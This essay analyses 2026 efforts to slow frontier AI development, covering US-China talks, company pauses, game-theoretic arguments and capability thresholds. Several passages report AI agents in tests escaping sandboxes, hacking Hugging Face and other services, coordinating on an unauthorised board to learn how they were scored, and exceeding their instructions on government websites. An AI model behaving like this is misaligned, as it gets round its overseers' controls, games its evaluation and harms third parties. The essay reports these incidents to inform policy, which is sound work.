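Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two decisions on AI, neither of which limits what either country may build. The countries would set up a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

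The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and more of the outcome was only spoken. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that President Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, they agreed to keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in the written statements.

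Like the hotline of 1963, the incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who talk regularly may come to trust each other more. But ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the September summit "short on breakthroughs" and noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed human control. So neither government can tell from the other's public statements whether they agree about the danger.

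In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could restrain one another without trust. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Like the firms' threat to race, it could remove the gain from cheating, but it is less credible because bombing a nuclear power's data centre risks a war, while a firm that resumes racing is doing what then suits it best. The threat also requires governments to notice a hidden project in time and to agree on how much progress counts as a bid for dominance, and a state that guessed wrong could start the conflict it feared.

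### Does everyone want a slower pace?

Some people want AI to advance as fast as possible because they expect it to do far more good than harm. Amodei understands the appeal. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean more deaths from diseases that AI could have helped cure.

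Suppose AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, and a one-year delay postpones all of this by a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks the total risk is 10 percent may find that easy to believe, but someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would reject the delay even if it removed the danger completely.

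A delay is also worthless if nobody uses the time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly, and he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of speed can accept this and still answer that researchers will learn even more from next year's models.

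Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has been among the most prominent. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. In October he attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill would count a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Sacks argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Amodei's company for the proposals he made in November.

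Rules with fixed costs do favour large companies. If every developer had to pay $10 million for an audit, a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend half its revenue on it, while the cost would be negligible for Anthropic. But a rule that made developers wait before using their most powerful new models for research would mainly restrict the leading companies. Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On those ideas, his disagreement with Anthropic is partly about which companies to cover, and Congress could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

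His advice to slow down without conditions suits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, because in an assurance game a leader can test whether others will follow. Sam Altman partly supported him, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before improving safety. But Amodei thinks some useful agreements about pace would be legally difficult without the government's help.

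Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue the maker for harm, than have the government approve models in advance. Liability makes carelessness expensive for a company whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. But Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described Anthropic as a $965 billion company. It might survive such a claim, but a small developer could not pay it. And no lawsuit could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed most people.

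Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and believes he is sincere, but doesn't think AI companies should set the pace or write their own rules. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Anthropic's policy change in February gives his argument some support. Karpf also wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic's shares began trading two months later.

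In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for binding rules on risk assessments, outside testing and the pace of development. This partly answers Karpf, since a company that wanted only to regulate itself would hardly need Congress. But a law can still suit a company that helped to draft it, and Karpf would prefer regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to use their existing powers. His objection is about who should decide, so it would stand even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere.

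### Telling sincerity from cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and would gain from making it whether or not it was true. A call for everyone to slow down can easily fit that description, and it may also help sales. Bloomberg noted in June that Anthropic had suggested a global slowdown days after filing confidentially to go public, and that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good.

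Asking a company to support a binding rule that covers everyone can help show whether it prefers a mutual slowdown to a mutual race. A company that prefers mutual racing, as in Deadlock, would refuse. One in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would accept, since it does better when everyone slows. But a leading company might also accept because the rule would preserve its lead. Its support is stronger evidence that it prefers a mutual slowdown if the rule would let others catch up, or if it also supported the rule when it was behind.

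Costly actions are more persuasive than words, but they don't always separate honest companies from dishonest ones. Suppose that convincing a rival to slow is worth $2 billion to a company that will keep its word and $3 billion to one that will secretly race. Both would sacrifice $1 billion to look trustworthy. If it cost $2.5 billion, only the dishonest company would do it.

Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to give up half of a three-month lead. It goes further than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But the delay doesn't commit Anthropic to going slowly afterwards, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the training run would have started in November anyway.

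Letting in outside evaluators is a better signal because it risks little for a company that keeps its word but could expose one that is secretly racing. Amodei has promised to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with desks and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could also help rivals detect cheating sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

The signal is credible only to the extent that the evaluators are independent, and Karpf doubts that they would be very independent. If the company or its backers pay them well, they have a reason to please it, and if they earn far less than the engineers beside them, many will end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He notes that bank supervisors also have desks inside banks, but the government requires their presence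 and can impose heavy fines.

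## Did the warnings of 2026 make anyone slow down?

Anthropic's six-week delay came after five months of accidents, open letters and calls for restraint. Those months are the best test so far of Yudkowsky's prediction that nothing short of a working AGI would act as a fire alarm.

### The accidents of the summer

In July, OpenAI put a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, through a cybersecurity test. The agents broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

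METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, another outside group, also concluded that the agents were trying to score well and had no longer-term scheme.

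Other developers also had accidents. Anthropic disclosed three in July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According to Anthropic, the model kept assuming it was in a simulation even after it came across evidence that it wasn't. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) appeared in August, and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) appeared in September.

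These were warning shots as defined earlier, because they revealed a danger and did little damage. People could still disagree about what the danger was. An engineer might see a badly sealed test environment, which a company can repair in weeks. Amodei saw the first sign of something much worse, and wrote in his September essay that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

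### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July and collected 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours, according to Nolan.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would require, because they thought the world didn't yet have them. They didn't promise to slow down or ask their employers to, so they asked for less than the title suggests. They were worried that AI would soon automate AI research, and their statement doesn't mention Hugging Face.

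John Schulman hoped that the letter would help establish common knowledge, and among the developers' employees it probably did. A worried researcher at Google could now read the names of worried researchers at OpenAI, and knew that they could read the Google names too. But the letter showed only that many people wanted the option of slowing down, not that any company would use it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, commented beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

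### Nine hours in September

By early September, some people inside the companies wanted more than an option to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the mood at OpenAI on 9 September. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just left Anthropic, warning that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

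Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This is the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier developer should treat as if its own agents had carried it out.

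*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the responses to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Musk endorsed the essay within an hour. The attack on Hugging Face had been public for weeks by then, but it hadn't prompted him to say anything similar. The essay seems to have worked rather like the cook's announcement at the picnic. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic on this point, because once one chief executive had said openly that the industry should slow down, the others could agree without looking weak or foolish.

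The agreement had limits. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supported independent evaluators but said companies also needed to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused the Americans of "fearmongering", and White reports that China had no plans to slow down. China's minister of state security, however, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

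### The White House

On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Later that month he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", since it was leading China by a lot (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

Yet on 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by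 31 January 2027.

Trump's tone softened further in the autumn. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

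The accord could still affect the race, because outside auditors might one day let each company check that its rivals are keeping their word. Amodei also sees the accord as pushing the whole industry towards the embedded evaluators he had proposed. But a company can set up a safety team, hire an auditor, meet every deadline and still train models as fast as it likes.

### What did developers hold back?

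Two companies did slow parts of their work, and they did so without waiting for a law or a treaty.

| Developer | When | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI | August–September | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Up to five weeks after announcing the delay |
| Anthropic | July–August | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some of it |
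| OpenAI | From 25 September | Training of its most powerful models | No end date announced |
| Anthropic | From November | Main training run for its next model | At least six weeks |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, sometimes by cheating. Both companies thought this had contributed to the accidents. OpenAI therefore paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments. The company said its largest planned run "remains on hold" even after that, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

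OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, which had not taken part in the attack but seemed dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested on 7 August that no frontier developer had ever committed to slowing a release over cyber risks. By 11 September the model was on sale, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

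In mid-August Anthropic said its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July accidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams had stopped developing new features. The pause may well have been under way when Anthropic said it didn't need one. If rivals don't hear about a pause, it can't persuade them to slow down too, though it may still make the company's own models safer.

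OpenAI paused training in September, just after its agents had escaped from a sandbox again despite the improvements it had made since July (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It had also found that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again.

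### How real was Anthropic's delay?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's own paragraph on the delay, which matches the news reports. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". It wanted to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no accident or suspected accident prompted the decision. Elsewhere in the essay, according to Lotz, he said that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed.

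Anthropic did not present its longest delay as a response to a warning shot. The attack on Hugging Face may have contributed indirectly, since Amodei had given it in September as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much the delay meant. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic had moved staff to safety work, which a company only pretending to slow down would be unlikely to do. A third thought that if the delay were fake, an employee would expose it after such a public announcement. Outsiders will be better able to judge once the embedded evaluators, who have begun work at Anthropic, report what they saw.

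The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its share sale on 19 November. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, especially in a company's first weeks on the market, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. But the shares would more likely have fallen if investors had expected the delay to make Anthropic lose its lead. Either they thought Anthropic could tolerate a six-week delay, or they didn't believe it was giving up much.

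OpenAI's troubles may also have meant that Anthropic lost less ground by delaying. One of StanislavKrym's commenters guessed that safety problems had set OpenAI back that autumn by about as long as Anthropic's delay. If two rivals each lose six weeks, the gap between them stays the same. Anthropic knew about OpenAI's September pause when it postponed its own training, which may have made it more willing to slow down. This is only a guess, since Amodei did not give it as a reason.

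### New models and measured progress

The pauses did not stop companies from releasing new models. Four days after its September announcement, OpenAI released a model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to the French site Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). In October, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, about its own new model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. A company that pauses training can still sell models it has already trained, so releases can continue for months after a pause begins.

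Measured progress didn't slow either. In November METR, which had looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. If Anthropic made no progress during six weeks of a year and worked at this doubled speed for the other 46, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as the year before. The true effect of the delay should be smaller, because only pretraining stopped.

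METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 30 percent in six weeks.

These measurements came too early to show whether the delays will have any effect. When the longer delays began, developers had already done much of the work on the models METR tested. A training run delayed from November to January will affect the models available later in 2027.

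### Do warning shots work?

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that people expect too much from warning shots. His main example was COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments still did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though few people have a financial interest in it. Soares reasoned that if a disaster on that scale could not stop this research, a smaller one was unlikely to stop AI, which has the backing of some of the world's richest companies.

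The pandemic is a weaker example than it looks, because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, so many people never saw it as a warning about research. The United States also eventually acted. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began and covered only US government funding.

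Soares could point out that AI developers in 2026 mostly fixed the specific thing that had gone wrong. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Both companies carried on developing AI. OpenAI's second escape then showed that its first repairs had been inadequate.

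The case that the warnings did slow some developers is also fairly strong. Before July, no frontier developer seems to have publicly stopped training its newest models because of an accident. By the end of September, OpenAI had done so twice and Anthropic once. Berkowitz reports that members of Congress begged the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session so that they could act on AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI was moving too fast, though polls taken only once can't show how much the accidents influenced that opinion.

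A warning can also make people speed up. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed a law that put large sums into scientific education to help the country catch up. The accidents of 2026 were less likely to provoke that response, because they showed American developers losing control of their own systems and gave no sign that a rival was ahead. If a Chinese model had broken into American companies instead, Washington might well have concluded that it needed to go faster.

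### Did the accidents cause the change?

The calls for restraint began before the accidents. On 4 June, Anthropic proposed that the leading developers agree to slow down or temporarily pause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). It argued that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight, which became the first of the two reasons in Amodei's September essay. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic had also started moving engineers to security work in April, according to Nolan. The accidents probably helped turn Anthropic's position into the whole industry's.

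Politics may explain some of the rest. The chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay 52 days before the midterm elections. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public was perhaps the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. David Sacks wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't now slow down voluntarily, their words would prove to have been a bid for favourable rules or an "election-season psyop". Anthropic announced its delay four weeks after the election, which counts against the psyop explanation. It counts less against the bid for favourable rules, because a new Congress was due to meet in January and might well take up AI.

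OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pause. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause, the company didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted Astra. Chips that aren't training a new model can run an existing one for paying customers, so OpenAI would have lost less from a pause than usual.

None of these motives rules out sincere fear. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman acknowledged that putting safety first would have drawbacks but said they would be worth accepting to keep people's confidence in American companies. A company that wants to reassure the public can for a long time act the same way as one that wants to avoid a catastrophe, but the two will act differently when safety requires a delay that the public would never notice.

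### Why has joint restraint not followed?

By 5 December, talking about slowing down had become normal among the heads of AI companies, but no binding agreement limited how fast any company could go. Every delay so far had been one company's decision about its own work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and fewer ad hoc decisions.

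This suggests that embarrassment was never the main obstacle for the companies. If it had been, they would have been much freer to slow down together after 12 September. After 2026, Grace's doubts about the embarrassment theory seem more plausible, and so does the view that incentives and trust matter more.

The companies' decisions to pause alone after the accidents are easier to explain. A developer whose agents attack other companies faces lawsuits, angry customers and the risk of another attack, whatever its rivals do. Pausing to fix the problem serves its own interests, just as a carmaker gains by recalling a car with faulty brakes. But most of the benefit of slowing AI development as a whole goes to others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes only because it has little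 choice.

Public agreement also leaves a company unsure whether its rivals will slow down. In the first assurance game described earlier, a developer needed a two-thirds chance that the others would slow before it would do so itself. Suppose that after 12 September Anthropic thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX were each 90 percent likely to hold back if it did. If their choices are independent, the chance that all three hold back is 73 percent, which is just enough. Including one Chinese developer with an even chance of holding back lowers the figure to 36 percent, too low for Anthropic to slow down.

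In their own statements, the companies don't promise much restraint either. Anthropic and OpenAI both want a slower race, but neither has offered to leave it. Amodei repeated in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable". On the same day, in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

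The companies have also not always welcomed the checks that would let others trust them. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, according to White. Around the same time, Amodei was promising evaluators the same access as an employee. The institute did test an early version of Mythos 5.2, as it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

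The simplest explanation is that there hasn't been enough time. Only twelve weeks passed between Amodei's September essay and 5 December. The superpowers took ten months after the Cuban missile crisis to sign a test ban, and governments took 28 months after news of the ozone hole to agree to the Montreal Protocol. Neither effort would have shown much progress after twelve weeks.

AI leaves less time to reach such agreements. If METR's trend continued, AI could complete tasks about seven times as long after ten months, the time the test ban took, and more than 200 times as long after 28 months, the time the Montreal Protocol took.

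## Can rules agreed in advance do the work of an alarm?

Rivals could save time by agreeing on how they will respond to a danger before it appears, which is the idea behind Grace's proposal to build an alarm for AI. Similarly, a family might agree that everyone will leave the house if the smoke detector goes off, so that nobody has to argue then about whether the smoke is serious.

### Canaries, if-then commitments and red lines

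Miners used to carry canaries, which collapsed from poisonous gas before people did. In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed looking for canaries in AI. His examples included fully driverless cars and AI doctors, and he thought their arrival would leave ample time to prepare for human-level AI. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but not everywhere or in all conditions, so people can still disagree about whether fully driverless cars have arrived. They can also say, as they did about chess, that driving needs less general intelligence than everyone thought.

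*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a more systematic way to choose warning signs, or "canaries". Experts map milestones in AI and draw arrows from each one to those it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, because many other abilities could follow soon after AI reaches it.

A canary warns people but doesn't commit them to anything. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, added the commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get this help. People who disagree about when such a model will exist can still make the same promise, and a sceptic may expect never to have to keep it. If-then commitments are therefore easiest to agree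 on while the danger seems far away, but they become harder to keep as it gets closer and keeping them requires real sacrifices.

A red line forbids something altogether, which makes it stricter than a rule that allows it once precautions are ready. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, the closest the United States and China had come was a spoken agreement about human control of military decisions.

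### What the companies promised

AI companies have written their own if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to act when AI reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability named in advance. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it withdrew in February 2026, was one such commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces that promise to the company's first policy, from 2023, and adds that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI now publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California and European requirements, but the companies still write most of the thresholds themselves.

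OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both include a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI that could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
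| Who decides | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What must follow | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, monitoring of all critical development work, alignment tests and public risk reports |
| If rivals are less careful | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under certain conditions | Anthropic need not follow its own stricter advice to the industry |

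OpenAI sets fairly demanding conditions for relaxing its requirements in response to a rival's risky release. It would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The public admission matters most for the race, because other companies would learn that OpenAI had loosened its rules and why.

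In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, though it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

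Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race. The promise about leading requires a lead, which American companies seldom have because they are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise about matching competitors lapses if even one of them is careless. Suppose two companies each promise to be careful if the other already is. They keep their promises if both are careful, but also if both race, because neither has to go first. Such promises recreate the assurance game and don't get anyone out of the worse equilibrium. A company could solve that problem by promising to slow down on a certain date and to stay slow only if its rivals followed within a month.

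Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky himself advocated the February changes to Anthropic's policy, and now thinks that the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and that companies should set aspirational goals instead. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses did that because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens. A promise offers little protection against competition if a company can drop it when competition gets fierce.

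### A threshold that OpenAI couldn't rule out

In August 2026, OpenAI's thresholds came about as close to working as an alarm as any company's have. After testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in cybersecurity, and said it had reached that conclusion only the night before. Under its framework, a model is critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. The company treated its uncertainty as a reason to act and slowed the release.

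The planned response was less clear. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard, but didn't describe that standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. So OpenAI had agreed on the trigger in advance, but was still working out the response when a model seemed to have reached that trigger and customers were waiting.

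Critics think the threshold for self-improvement has worse problems. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that it would trigger too late. At five times the old speed, the company would make almost three years' worth of progress in seven months before it had to stop. The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generation" of models or say how many months "several" means, and that no outside evaluator checked this category for GPT-5.5. It proposes a halt when AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body.

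### How Anthropic crossed its own line

Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress could require algorithms to improve three times as fast as usual. The company counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. Suppose that, in a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain. To match that in one year while computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

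Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes about nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in its study of Anthropic. She guesses that AI was making the company's researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about 12 times as fast. AI may therefore have already transformed the research by the time overall progress doubles.

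Anthropic and METR spent much of 2026 trying to establish whether that had happened. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

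METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. But according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

Anthropic had also changed the definition of the threshold on 8 July. Under the new wording, the threshold would not be met if AI was making research dramatically faster but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The change is reasonable in itself, but a rival has little reason to trust a threshold that the same company defines, measures and can revise a week before the date in question.

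The estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed comes from METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on eleven weeks of access. The study compared Anthropic's progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and Brinsa notes that the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times that pace or by three times. The main benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

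The team put AI's share of the speed-up in October at roughly 80 percent. If the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Anthropic's rule requires the total pace to double, but AI only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so AI's smaller contribution would not in itself be disqualifying.

A threshold of 2 is not much use as a shared boundary when reasonable measurements run from 1.1 to 2.9, even though a threshold chosen by people was supposed to avoid the trouble that unknown natural thresholds cause for cooperation. If two rivals had agreed to stop at a doubling, the one that wanted to continue could have defended a figure of 1.5, and the other could not have proved it wrong.

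### An announcement in a share filing

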